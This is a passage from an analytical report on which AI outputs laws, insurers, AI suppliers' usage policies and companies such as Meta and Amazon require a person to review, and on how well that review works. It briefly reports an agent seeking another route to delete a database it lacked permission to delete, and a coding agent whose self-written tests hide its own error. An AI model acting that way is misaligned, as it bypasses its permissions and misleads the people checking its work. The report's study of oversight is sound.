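Nolla's software also appears to be a device under the FDA's test, both because it analyzes photographs of the patient's face and because it gives the result to the patient. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke said that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the FDA had authorized the product. The agency might not intervene. It had already signaled that it would not do so over AI renewals, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*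 (2026).

### Who signs in a hospital

Hospitals mostly rely on older rules about signatures. In hospitals that take part in Medicare, the US health program for older and disabled people, the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service must authenticate each entry in the patient's record. A radiologist or other practitioner must also sign the reports of their interpretations, even if an AI system drafted the reports.

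Clinicians must also review the notes written by software that listens to appointments. At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, they review and edit the draft before it enters the record. Signing the note makes the clinician answerable for it, but doesn't show how carefully they read it.

Professional bodies want clinicians to keep this responsibility. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians who use AI remain responsible for their decisions and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack "appropriate physician oversight". In 2020, two US radiology societies urged the FDA not to authorize autonomous AI in radiology without stricter testing and monitoring. These groups know the work well,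 but their members could lose some of it to AI, so trials such as MASAI deserve more weight than the groups' general warnings.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with an industry coalition in September 2025. The guidance focuses on governance, local testing, monitoring and staff training, and leaves each hospital to decide which outputs a clinician must sign off on. A hospital can therefore require a doctor to approve every AI-drafted message to patients while letting a nurse dismiss an AI alert that a patient's condition is worsening.

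Some states have added their own rules. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. Illinois bars therapists from using AI treatment plans that a licensed professional has not reviewed and approved. California requires a clinic that sends an AI-written message containing clinical information to disclose that AI wrote it and tell the patient how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Relying on the disclaimer instead of a reviewer may be sensible for a routine reminder about test preparation, but it does little to correct a mistake in a message about a worrying result.

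### Insurance and California's SB 1120

Health insurers check whether a treatment is medically necessary, often before they agree to pay for it. Suppose a doctor requests an MRI for a patient with back pain. The insurer's software compares the request with the insurer's criteria and may approve it at once if it meets them. If it doesn't, a nurse may ask for more records. Most of the laws below then require a clinician to decide before the insurer can refuse the request.

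California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers' AI tools also may not base a decision solely on data about groups of patients.

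Lawyers disagree about whether approvals need a clinician too. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read the law as requiring one for any finding of medical necessity, including an approval. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) summarizes the requirement in similarly broad terms. But the ban on decisions by AI mentions only denials, delays and modifications, and the California State Senate page on the bill describes its purpose the same way. The narrower reading, that only those decisions need a clinician, is more convincing. Under the broader one, the patient with back pain would have to wait for a clinician to confirm what the doctor and the software already agreed on.

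California law gives insurers five business days to decide standard cases and 72 hours to decide urgent ones, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The state's Department of Managed Health Care can audit denial rates. The law sets no minimum time for the clinician's review, so an insurer with too few clinicians could meet its deadlines by having them rush.

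Other states and the federal government have written similar rules, with some important differences in wording:

| Rule | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 2024 | A clinician with suitable expertise reviews any refusal based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it |
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care; a clinician decides on medical necessity |
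| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial, delay or modification |
| WISeR | January 2026 | A licensed clinician makes any decision against coverage |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgment |

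Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer could argue that AI was not the sole basis for a denial if a physician glanced at the file. In Texas, the insurer might have to show that its software did not make the refusal even in part, which is hard if the physician saw the case only because the software recommended denying it. Arizona's law deals most directly with rubber-stamping, because it bars the medical director from relying solely on a recommendation from another source.

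State laws also leave out many patients. They generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for Medicare patients, follow federal rules instead.

### Medicare Advantage and WISeR

The federal rule for Medicare Advantage applies whether or not the insurer used AI. In guidance from February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said insurers can use algorithms to help with coverage decisions but must base each decision on the individual patient. If an algorithm predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing facility, for example, the insurer can't stop paying on day 14 for that reason alone and must look at the patient's current condition. CMS later proposed more specific rules on AI in Medicare Advantage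 but did not adopt them in its 2025 rule.

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly, has required far fewer approvals in advance. The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) program changes this for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS designed it to run from January 2026 to the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for treatments such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A provider who does not request approval in advance faces a review before payment.

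The software can help approve a request, but a licensed clinician has to make any decision against coverage. Providers can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. CMS also planned to exempt providers whose requests nearly always pass, basing the exemption on the provider's track record rather than the AI's.

The payment system is concerning because CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so they can earn more when their reviewers refuse more. CMS adjusts the payments for quality and audits the companies, but the clinicians who are supposed to catch wrongful refusals still work for businesses that profit from refusals. A reviewer paid from a separate budget would be a stronger safeguard.

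### Why refusals need a clinician and approvals usually don't

The best argument for treating refusals differently from approvals is that a clinician has already seen the patient. If the software refuses the MRI scan, it overrides the doctor who requested it, and without a reviewer no clinician would have supported the result, whereas an approval is consistent with that doctor's judgment. A patient who is wrongly refused may also go without treatment during the appeal. The insurer's financial interest is another reason to review refusals, since each one saves it money, at least in the short run.

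Reviewing only refusals also takes much less time. Medicare Advantage insurers handled about 50 million requests for prior approval in 2023 and fully or partly denied about 3.2 million, according to the health research organization KFF. If each review took 10 minutes, checking every request would take about 8.3 million hours, while checking only the denials would take about 530,000. The actual time for denials would be somewhat higher, because clinicians also look at requests that they end up approving. If clinicians had to review every request, patients with straightforward ones would wait longer for no obvious benefit.

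Wrongful approvals can also do harm. A patient may have an operation that doesn't help and carries a risk of infection, and other people pay for it through premiums or taxes. CMS reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $256 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and attributes much of the rise to abuse. The treating doctor's request is a weak safeguard when the doctor profits from the treatment. Patients are also unlikely to appeal an approval, so these mistakes can continue for years unless someone looks for them.

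A second objection is that the clinician may add little. A physician who receives only the doubtful requests can guess what the software found, as Canada's immigration officers can. Reporting on the insurers Cigna and naviHealth also suggests that some reviews were very brief or closely followed an algorithm. In *SB 1120* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that AI can hide human bias behind apparent mathematical neutrality. A rushed physician who signs the software's recommendation could hide that bias further, because the refusal would then look like a medical opinion.

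The supporters of these laws have their own interests. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored SB 1120, and its members earn more when insurers refuse less care. The interests of physicians and patients largely coincide here, so this doesn't make the rule a bad one. But it may help explain why the laws contain so little about unnecessary treatment.

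On balance, having clinicians review denials but not approvals makes sense for individual requests, provided they have time to disagree with the software. It works less well for spotting patterns of unnecessary treatment. To find these, insurers could have clinicians check a random sample of automatic approvals, weighted toward expensive or invasive procedures, much as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. Patients with routine requests would still get an immediate answer, and insurers would learn how often their software wrongly approves treatment.

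## What human review do AI suppliers require of their customers?

Insurers, hospitals and employers often build their tools on another company's AI model, and some of that company's conditions of use require human review. Because this duty comes from a contract, it can apply where no law requires it. But it protects people less than a law would, since a rejected job applicant, for example, usually can't enforce a contract between an employer and its supplier.

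Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for the Claude models, in its current form since November 12, 2026, requires human review of recommendations about individuals in 11 areas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and give 12 areas as examples.

Both lists include employment, housing, education, finance and credit, insurance, law, medicine, government services and migration. Anthropic also lists access to health care, such as places on a waiting list, and the outcome of civil and arbitration cases. OpenAI adds critical infrastructure, safety components of products, and national security and law enforcement. These additions make OpenAI's list similar to the high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, while Anthropic's is closer to the consequential decisions in Colorado's Act.

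| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A qualified person reviews advice to an individual before it goes out | Anyone offering a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a license must involve a licensed professional |
| Decisions | A qualified person reviews the recommendation before anyone acts on it | A person reviews actions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services |
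| Who can review | Someone with training or experience in the field, authority to change the output, and any license the law requires | A licensed professional for licensed advice; no definition for other actions |
| Telling the person affected | Required for both advice and decisions | No general duty |
| Business customers | Covered if the output advises or decides about a specific individual | Same rules as for everyone else |
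| Favorable decisions | Four kinds need no reviewer | No exemption |
| Police decisions | Claude may not make or suggest them | OpenAI must approve the use first |

Anthropic's policy requires the reviewer to "meaningfully review" each recommendation. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study only glanced at red-rated candidates, which would break that policy if the tool ran on Claude. OpenAI does not define human review, so an employer using its models could argue that a glance is enough.

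Anthropic's rule is also stricter than much of the law. UK law usually accepts review on request, but if an employer's software runs on Claude, a qualified person has to review every rejection before it goes out. The company with 10,000 applications therefore can't choose the cheaper option of reviewing only on request. OpenAI's policy does not specify when the review must happen, although a ban on automation "without human review" most naturally means that the review comes first.

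Neither policy relaxes its requirement for human review when a system has proved reliable. If a company used Claude to run the later phases of Utah's prescription pilots, in which physicians review decisions only afterward, it would appear to break Anthropic's policy even with the state's permission.

### When Claude can act without a reviewer

Anthropic lets customers act without a reviewer on four kinds of decision, if the law allows it and the result is wholly favorable to the person:

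- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a health care service or program
- granting or continuing a public benefit or service.

An insurer could therefore use Claude to pay a $5,000 claim in full without human review, but a person would have to review a decision to pay only $4,500 of it. The US insurance laws that reserve refusals for clinicians follow the same reasoning. Under both, unnecessary treatment can be approved without a person checking it.

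The exemption doesn't cover decisions about jobs, loans or housing. Anthropic doesn't say why, but there are good reasons to leave them out. Moving one job applicant up a ranking moves another down, and a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it.

Anthropic does not require human review of work that it does not count as a high-risk recommendation, such as providing general information, applying a fixed rule, or explaining a decision that a qualified person has already given. It also excludes internal summaries unless they are the final recommendation, which leaves a gap like the one in Colorado's Act.

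A different rule applies when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone and no person approves its commands. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. In Baum and Laux's terms, this person is on the loop. The rule makes sense because approving each movement of a robot arm would be impractical. Unlike the rules on decisions, it also requires something other than the model to enforce limits on such things as speed, force or dose, and those limits still work if the supervisor stops paying attention.

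### Google, Microsoft and downloadable models

Google and Microsoft have used broader wording. The December 17, 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bars automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk areas unless a human supervises. Its examples include employment, health care, finance, housing, insurance and social welfare. "Supervision" could mean monitoring the system as a whole instead of reading each output. The policy also bars customers from deceptively presenting AI output as purely human work, a much narrower rule than Anthropic's requirement that customers tell everyone affected.

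In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services required appropriate human oversight of decisions with a consequential impact on matters such as a person's legal position, finances or job opportunities. This requirement applied whatever the customer's industry, but customers had to judge for themselves which impacts were consequential.

Suppliers of models with downloadable weights have less control, because customers can run the models on their own computers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a license that prohibited using it for fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. A month later, it released its R1 model under the MIT License, a standard software license with no restrictions on use, and in March 2025 it released an updated V3 under the same license. DeepSeek therefore doesn't require an employer that screens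 applicants with one of these later models to have a person review the decisions, though the law may. Meta's April 2025 policy for its Llama 4 models prohibits the unlicensed practice of professions such as law and medicine but includes no general requirement that a person review decisions.

### How the duties have changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from using its models for automated decisions about jobs, housing and eligibility for financial products. It required a qualified professional to review content only when a business gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice.

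In June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced those bans with a requirement that a qualified professional review the decision. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the 2023 ban covered only "automated" decisions and did not specify how much human involvement would exempt a decision. Still, the new policy specified what a bank or employer had to do to use the model for these decisions.

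The 2024 policy also required review of news and other media content that customers generated and published automatically. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this category in November 2026. The high-risk rules therefore no longer require an editor to read articles written by Claude before a news site publishes them. This fits the current policy's focus on individuals who receive advice or are the subject of a decision. But a false article can damage someone's reputation as badly as a wrong decision about them, and an editor might have caught it. Anthropic still prohibits misleading information about people, but that rule doesn't require anyone to check an article before publication.

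Anthropic has also changed how it treats business customers. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the review duty to "consumer-facing" outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. That left some doubt about whether the duty covered an employer's internal ranking of applicants, which the applicants never see. The current policy removes the doubt by listing the screening, ranking and rejection of candidates. It also replaces the "qualified professional" with a qualified person who has suitable training or experience, a description that better fits a hiring manager.

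Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards the review duties as unchanged, but points out that a company's customers or its own lawyers can now hold that company to the explicit wording.

OpenAI has widened its human review requirement. The October 2025 version of its *Usage policies* required human review of high-stakes "decisions", while the current version covers "actions", which include transactions and submissions. The new wording suits AI agents, which can do serious damage without making a decision about anyone. For example, an agent that submits a visa application with the wrong dates could lead to the visa being refused. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* similarly bars users from letting its ChatGPT agent make automated decisions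 in sensitive areas without human involvement.

The narrower duty concerns professional advice. OpenAI's 2025 policy prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. The current ban applies to people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others. It clearly doesn't cover a tenant who asks ChatGPT about their own lease, but a company that sells a chatbot for tenants has to involve a lawyer if the advice requires a license.

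### Who pays if the review fails

The supplier's policy, which is part of the contract, lists the uses that need a reviewer, and the customer has to provide one. Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating them, with human review "as appropriate".

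Other clauses set out who pays for mistakes. AI suppliers commonly disclaim any warranty, or promise, that outputs will be accurate. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal costs. OpenAI's *Service Terms* include an indemnity for customers who face claims that an output infringes intellectual property, subject to exclusions. It would not cover an employer sued for discrimination over a rejected job applicant. Software contracts often also require a customer who breaks the usage rules to cover the supplier's costs if someone sues.

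Suppose an employer's reviewer approves a wrongful rejection without reading the file, and the applicant sues the employer. The employer will probably struggle to recover its losses from the supplier. If the contract has a customer indemnity, the employer may also have to pay the supplier's legal costs. But the applicant isn't bound by the contract and can still sue the supplier under discrimination law, as Derek Mobley did with Workday.

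The reviewer may also be several contracts away from the supplier. A software company can get Claude through a cloud provider, build a hiring tool on it and sell the tool to an employer. Anthropic's policy covers all of them, including the end users of products that contain Claude. But the employer's managers do the reviewing, and they may never have seen the policy. The software company would need to pass the duty on in its own contract and design the tool so that managers can review each candidate.

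Large customers can sometimes negotiate different rules. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners. In separate principles for national security work, OpenAI rules out high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, without "appropriate human judgment". That wording, like the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, leaves a lot of room to argue about what is appropriate.

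### Whether suppliers check

Both companies monitor use and can cut off customers who break their rules. Rijo notes that Anthropic's policy now lets it act when it suspects a violation, while the previous policy referred to learning of one. This could matter for human review, because a supplier will rarely have proof that a customer skipped it.

Neither policy gives an example of a customer losing access for failing to provide a reviewer. Anthropic said its latest changes drew on misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Suppliers may enforce the duty by warning or suspending customers privately, but there is little public evidence of enforcement for a customer or regulator to rely on.

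A supplier mainly sees what goes into its model and what comes out, so it may not be able to tell whether a person reviews the output. If an employer asks Claude to rank 200 CVs, the request looks the same whether a manager later reads every CV or only the top ten. The supplier would see more if an agent also sent the rejection emails. If the agent sent 5,000 rejections within minutes of scoring the applications, with no pause for approval, the supplier would have good reason to suspect that nobody had reviewed them.

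The best argument for leaving the duty of review with the customer is that the employer knows the job, holds the applicants' files and employs the people who can review them. A supplier that wanted to check each review would need access to confidential records, and it would often lack the expertise to judge them.

But suppliers can check more than they do. The changelog in OpenAI's policies shows that the company once reviewed apps and required customers to register them. In November 2022 it replaced registration with a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Reviewing every application would be much harder now, but OpenAI still requires advance approval for law enforcement uses and for services that resell direct access to its models. Anthropic runs verification programs for customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences who want adjusted safeguards. So both companies are willing to examine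 some customers when they consider the risk high enough.

Suppliers could do something similar for large customers in hiring or insurance. A supplier could ask an insurer how many claims each reviewer handles per hour, or what share of planted errors the reviewers catch. Neither usage policy requires customers to keep such records. Without them, a supplier can fairly say that it told the customer to provide a reviewer, but it has little basis for saying that the review works.

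## Which AI outputs do companies have their own staff check?

Companies also use AI to approve product launches, write code and run financial models. They mostly write their own review rules for this work and seldom publish them. Much of the evidence comes from leaked documents, which the companies sometimes dispute, and from interviews with staff.

### Product launches at Meta

Meta checks new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before launch, looking for risks such as privacy violations and harm to children. Under a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, it must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product. People used to carry out nearly all of Meta's risk reviews. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that the company planned to automate up to 90% of them. The internal documents describe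 this process:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. An AI system identifies the risks and sets requirements, in most cases instantly.
3. The team confirms that it has met the requirements and launches.
4. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

No accident led to this rule. Meta wanted to launch products faster as it competed with companies such as TikTok and OpenAI.

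Letting the product team decide whether to involve a reviewer is the weak point. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and Meta judges their teams partly on how quickly they launch. A team can also miss a risk in good faith. For example, a team that uses location data an app already collects to suggest nearby friends could truthfully answer that the feature collects nothing new, although it might reveal where a teenager lives.

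Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. But the documents show that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. "Low-risk" must therefore mean that a team's answers to the questionnaire indicated little risk in its particular project, whatever the subject of the review.

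Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the program, gives Meta's own account a year later in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). He writes that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts double-check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and high-impact problems. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. If it did 30,000 and automated 90%, people would still have 3,000 to do. Protti says the new system produces better results but gives no error rates from before or after the change. Meta could measure them by having experts review a random sample of approved projects without seeing the AI's answer.

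### Code changes at Amazon

Amazon tightened its rules after a series of outages on its shopping site in early March 2026. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reported that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on March 2 and 6.3 million in another on March 5. Accounts conflict on what Amazon did next.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that Amazon started requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. NDTV describes a different rule, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Two people had to review each change, and engineers had to document the change in an internal approval tool.

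Amazon denies in a blog post that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. These statements contradict the Financial Times report, but they may not contradict the report about the reset, because that rule covers every change to a critical system, whether or not AI was used.

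The cause of the outages is also in dispute. Roytburg (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an early version of an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

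If Amazon's explanation is right, a person made the change, so a rule requiring review only of AI-written code would have missed the problem, while one based on the importance of the system would have covered it. According to the internal documents, the change behind the March 5 outage skipped the formal documentation and approval process, so Amazon needed software that blocks unapproved changes more than it needed another reviewer.

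Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a smaller disruption already in December 2025, involving its coding tool Kiro. Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting access permissions, according to GeekWire. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, from the critical newsletter Last Week in AWS, reports that the company responded by requiring peer review of AI-generated changes to live systems, but objects that Amazon has been laying off the people who would do the reviewing. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Many of them were not engineering jobs, but requiring two reviewers per change adds a lot of work for any team that has shrunk. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

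### How developers check software agents

Even where a company requires review, developers usually decide how closely to look. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use agents that write and change software. The developers oversaw the agents in four ways:

- They set limits and instructions before giving the agent a task.
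- They worked out a plan with the agent before it wrote any code.
- They watched the agent work and stepped in when it went wrong.
- They reviewed the finished code.

The first two can prevent a mistake that would be hard to find later in a long piece of code. A developer who reads the agent's plan may notice in a minute that the agent would replace a payment system instead of repairing it.

Reviewing the finished code was difficult, and some developers took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is risky if the agent also wrote the tests. For example, if a shop gives refunds for 30 days but the agent reads this as 30 working days, it could write both the code and the tests to match that mistake, and every test would pass. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

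Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and all 17 used agents at least weekly, so the study can't show how common these habits are. Most participants were experienced programmers, and the researchers expect that people who understand agents less would find the work harder.

### How banks rank their models

Banks have formal rules for deciding how much checking a model needs, though these rules mainly concern the model as a whole. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. The new guidance ranks models by materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business, for example the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models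 that help manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier.

Suppose a bank uses one model to approve mortgages worth $20 billion and another to predict how much cash its branches need. The bank would normally have experts test the mortgage model's assumptions and data before using it, and would later compare the model's predictions with actual defaults. The experts must be independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. The bank may only need to list the cash model and monitor its performance. The guidance doesn't require a person to read each mortgage decision.

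This ranking protects the bank better than it protects borrowers. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and exposure depends on the bank's business. A model for small emergency loans could be immaterial to a large bank, even though wrongly refusing a loan might leave someone unable to pay rent.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly, but regulators still expect banks to control the risks of using them. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

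Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has asked banks to rank models by complexity as well as materiality (Supervisory Statement 1/23), so a model whose results are hard to explain can get closer scrutiny. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 118 financial firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality and 16% as high. They said that only 2% made fully autonomous decisions. Firms may have a reason to rate their own systems low, because a high rating brings more work.

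### Why financial officials doubt human review

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned how much banks should rely on a human in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the officials thought it more important for firms to remain accountable overall for what AI does.

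Suppose an AI agent investigates a suspicious payment. It chooses which records to open, decides which ones matter and writes a recommendation, which an employee approves. The employee may never learn about a record that the agent didn't open. Checking the recommendation can't correct that omission, but testing the agent on past cases with known answers might reveal it.

Financial firms made a similar point at meetings with the Bank of England (2026) in late 2025. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring whole systems and on setting limits around their results. They also said that banks could not keep validating models in the traditional way as agents spread, because it is no longer practical to understand how a complex model turns inputs into outputs. These firms would save money if supervisors expected fewer manual checks, but the problem with agents is real.

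In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 nonbinding practices for financial firms in a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They still include human oversight, along with assessments of materiality and risk, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). But the FSB's advice on oversight accounts for how little people can review at scale, and it points banks toward using AI to monitor AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. AI monitoring could catch more errors than a tired employee would, unless both systems have the same blind spot. Banks still need staff who can look at individual complaints, because accountability for the whole process doesn't help a customer whose payment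 an AI agent has wrongly blocked.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many companies that handle large numbers of similar cases let the software's confidence decide which ones a person sees. In a 2025 quarterly report quoted by Allyn and Bond, Meta wrote that it was using AI to screen out some posts that it was "highly confident" did not break its rules, so that reviewers could spend their time on posts more likely to. The usual method works like this:

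1. The model gives each case a score from 0 to 1. In content moderation, this could be the estimated probability that a post breaks the rules.
2. The company chooses two thresholds, such as 0.05 and 0.95.
3. The software leaves up posts that score below the lower threshold and removes those above the upper one.
4. A person decides on everything in between.

An insurer might use only one threshold for claims, so that software never refuses a claim by itself. It could pay automatically when the software is at least 95% confident that a claim is valid, and send all other claims to an employee.

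The formula from the start of this report can be used to set the thresholds. In its example, a reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly overturns 2% of right ones. Either kind of error costs $1,000, and a review costs $8. If p is the chance that the software is wrong about a case, review is worthwhile when 600p − 20(1 − p) − 8 is above zero, or when p is above about 4.5%. Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95 are therefore close to the best choice. If leaving up a harmful post costs $10,000 instead, the lower threshold should fall to about 0.005, and people would review many more posts.

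All of this assumes that the scores are accurate, so that about 98% of the posts scoring 0.98 break the rules. Models' scores are often inaccurate. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tended to be overconfident, which means they were right less often than their scores implied.

Suppose a company scores 10,000 posts, and reviewers get 10% of their cases wrong. With accurate scores, the software is wrong about 2% of the posts it handles alone. With an overconfident model, 6% of the posts it leaves up break the rules and 10% of those it removes are harmless:

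| Score | Posts | Who decides | Errors with accurate scores | Errors with an overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 6,500 | Software leaves the post up | 130 | 390 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 2,000 | A person | 200 | 200 |
| Above 0.95 | 1,500 | Software removes the post | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 360 | 740 |

The overconfident model doubles the number of errors, but the reviewers can't tell because they still receive 2,000 posts and get 200 wrong. The software makes all the extra mistakes on posts it never sends them. Moving the thresholds further apart would catch some of these, but not a threat in new slang that the model scores at 0.001.

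The company can find the problem by having people check a random sample of the posts that the software handled alone. In a sample of 400 posts left up, reviewers should find about 8 violations if the scores are accurate and about 24 if the model is overconfident. The company can then correct the scores or move the thresholds. Without a sample, it learns about wrongly removed posts only when users appeal, and about harmful posts only when someone reports them.

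### Singapore's harm matrix

A confidence score measures how likely an error is, but not how much harm the error would do. Singapore's general framework for AI governance, last revised in 2020, includes a matrix that rates the probability and severity of harm as high or low, to help companies choose how much human involvement a decision needs. An online shop that recommends products can leave the choice to software, because a poor recommendation does little harm and the customer can ignore it. The matrix is not a strict rule, and under the framework, companies should also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether it is practical for a person to take part.

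The ride-hailing company Grab described applying this approach to matching drivers with passengers. It made more than 5,000 matches a minute, too many for people to review, and it judged that a poor match would seldom hurt anyone, so it let software decide and monitored the results. That is sensible for a single ride, but a driver who gets slightly worse rides all month could lose a good deal of income, and a matrix used to assess one decision at a time will not show this.

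In January 2026, IMDA extended the approach to AI agents. Companies still assess how likely and how serious harm is, but they now consider what the agent can do as well as what it decides. Harm could be more serious if the agent can change records rather than only read them, or if nobody can undo its actions. Harm is more likely if the task is complex or the agent has a lot of freedom. A company can therefore lower the risk by limiting the agent instead of adding a reviewer. For example, if an agent that answers customers' billing questions can read accounts but can't issue refunds, the company doesn't need a person to approve refunds by the agent.

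### Amazon's case against constant approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued in a June 2026 interview with the technology news site The Register that companies put too much faith in human approval, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He compares reviewers to emergency room nurses, who jump at every alarm on their first day but respond less after weeks of false ones. He says people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

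Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the activity log records which employee it was working for. If the agent causes an outage, the employee who deployed it is responsible. Amazon also limits what agents can do, in three ways:

- Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions.
- Each agent has a maximum level of access.
- Temporary permissions allow only what the current task needs.

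Brandwine admits that none of this is foolproof. An agent asked to upgrade a database may try to delete it and build a new one, and if it lacks permission, it may look for another way to delete it. Amazon gets better results by also explaining to the agent why the action would cause harm.

Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells AI agents and would benefit if its customers dropped slow manual checks. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that Brandwine is wrong about attention. A more serious objection is that the argument applies to frequent, repetitive approvals and has little bearing on rare ones. An engineer who approves 200 routine commands a day will probably stop reading them, but may still pay close attention to one request a month to delete a customer database. Permissions block only the actions that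 someone thought to prohibit, and knowing who is responsible for a deletion does not restore the database.

Amazon's own practice supports this objection. Three months before the interview, its retail business had reportedly added a second reviewer for changes to its most important systems. In June 2025, Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said that high-stakes systems would still need human oversight, while agents could act more freely where errors would do little harm (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Brandwine makes a good case for removing most routine approvals, but companies should have people approve the few actions that would be very hard to reverse.

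### How many companies have written rules

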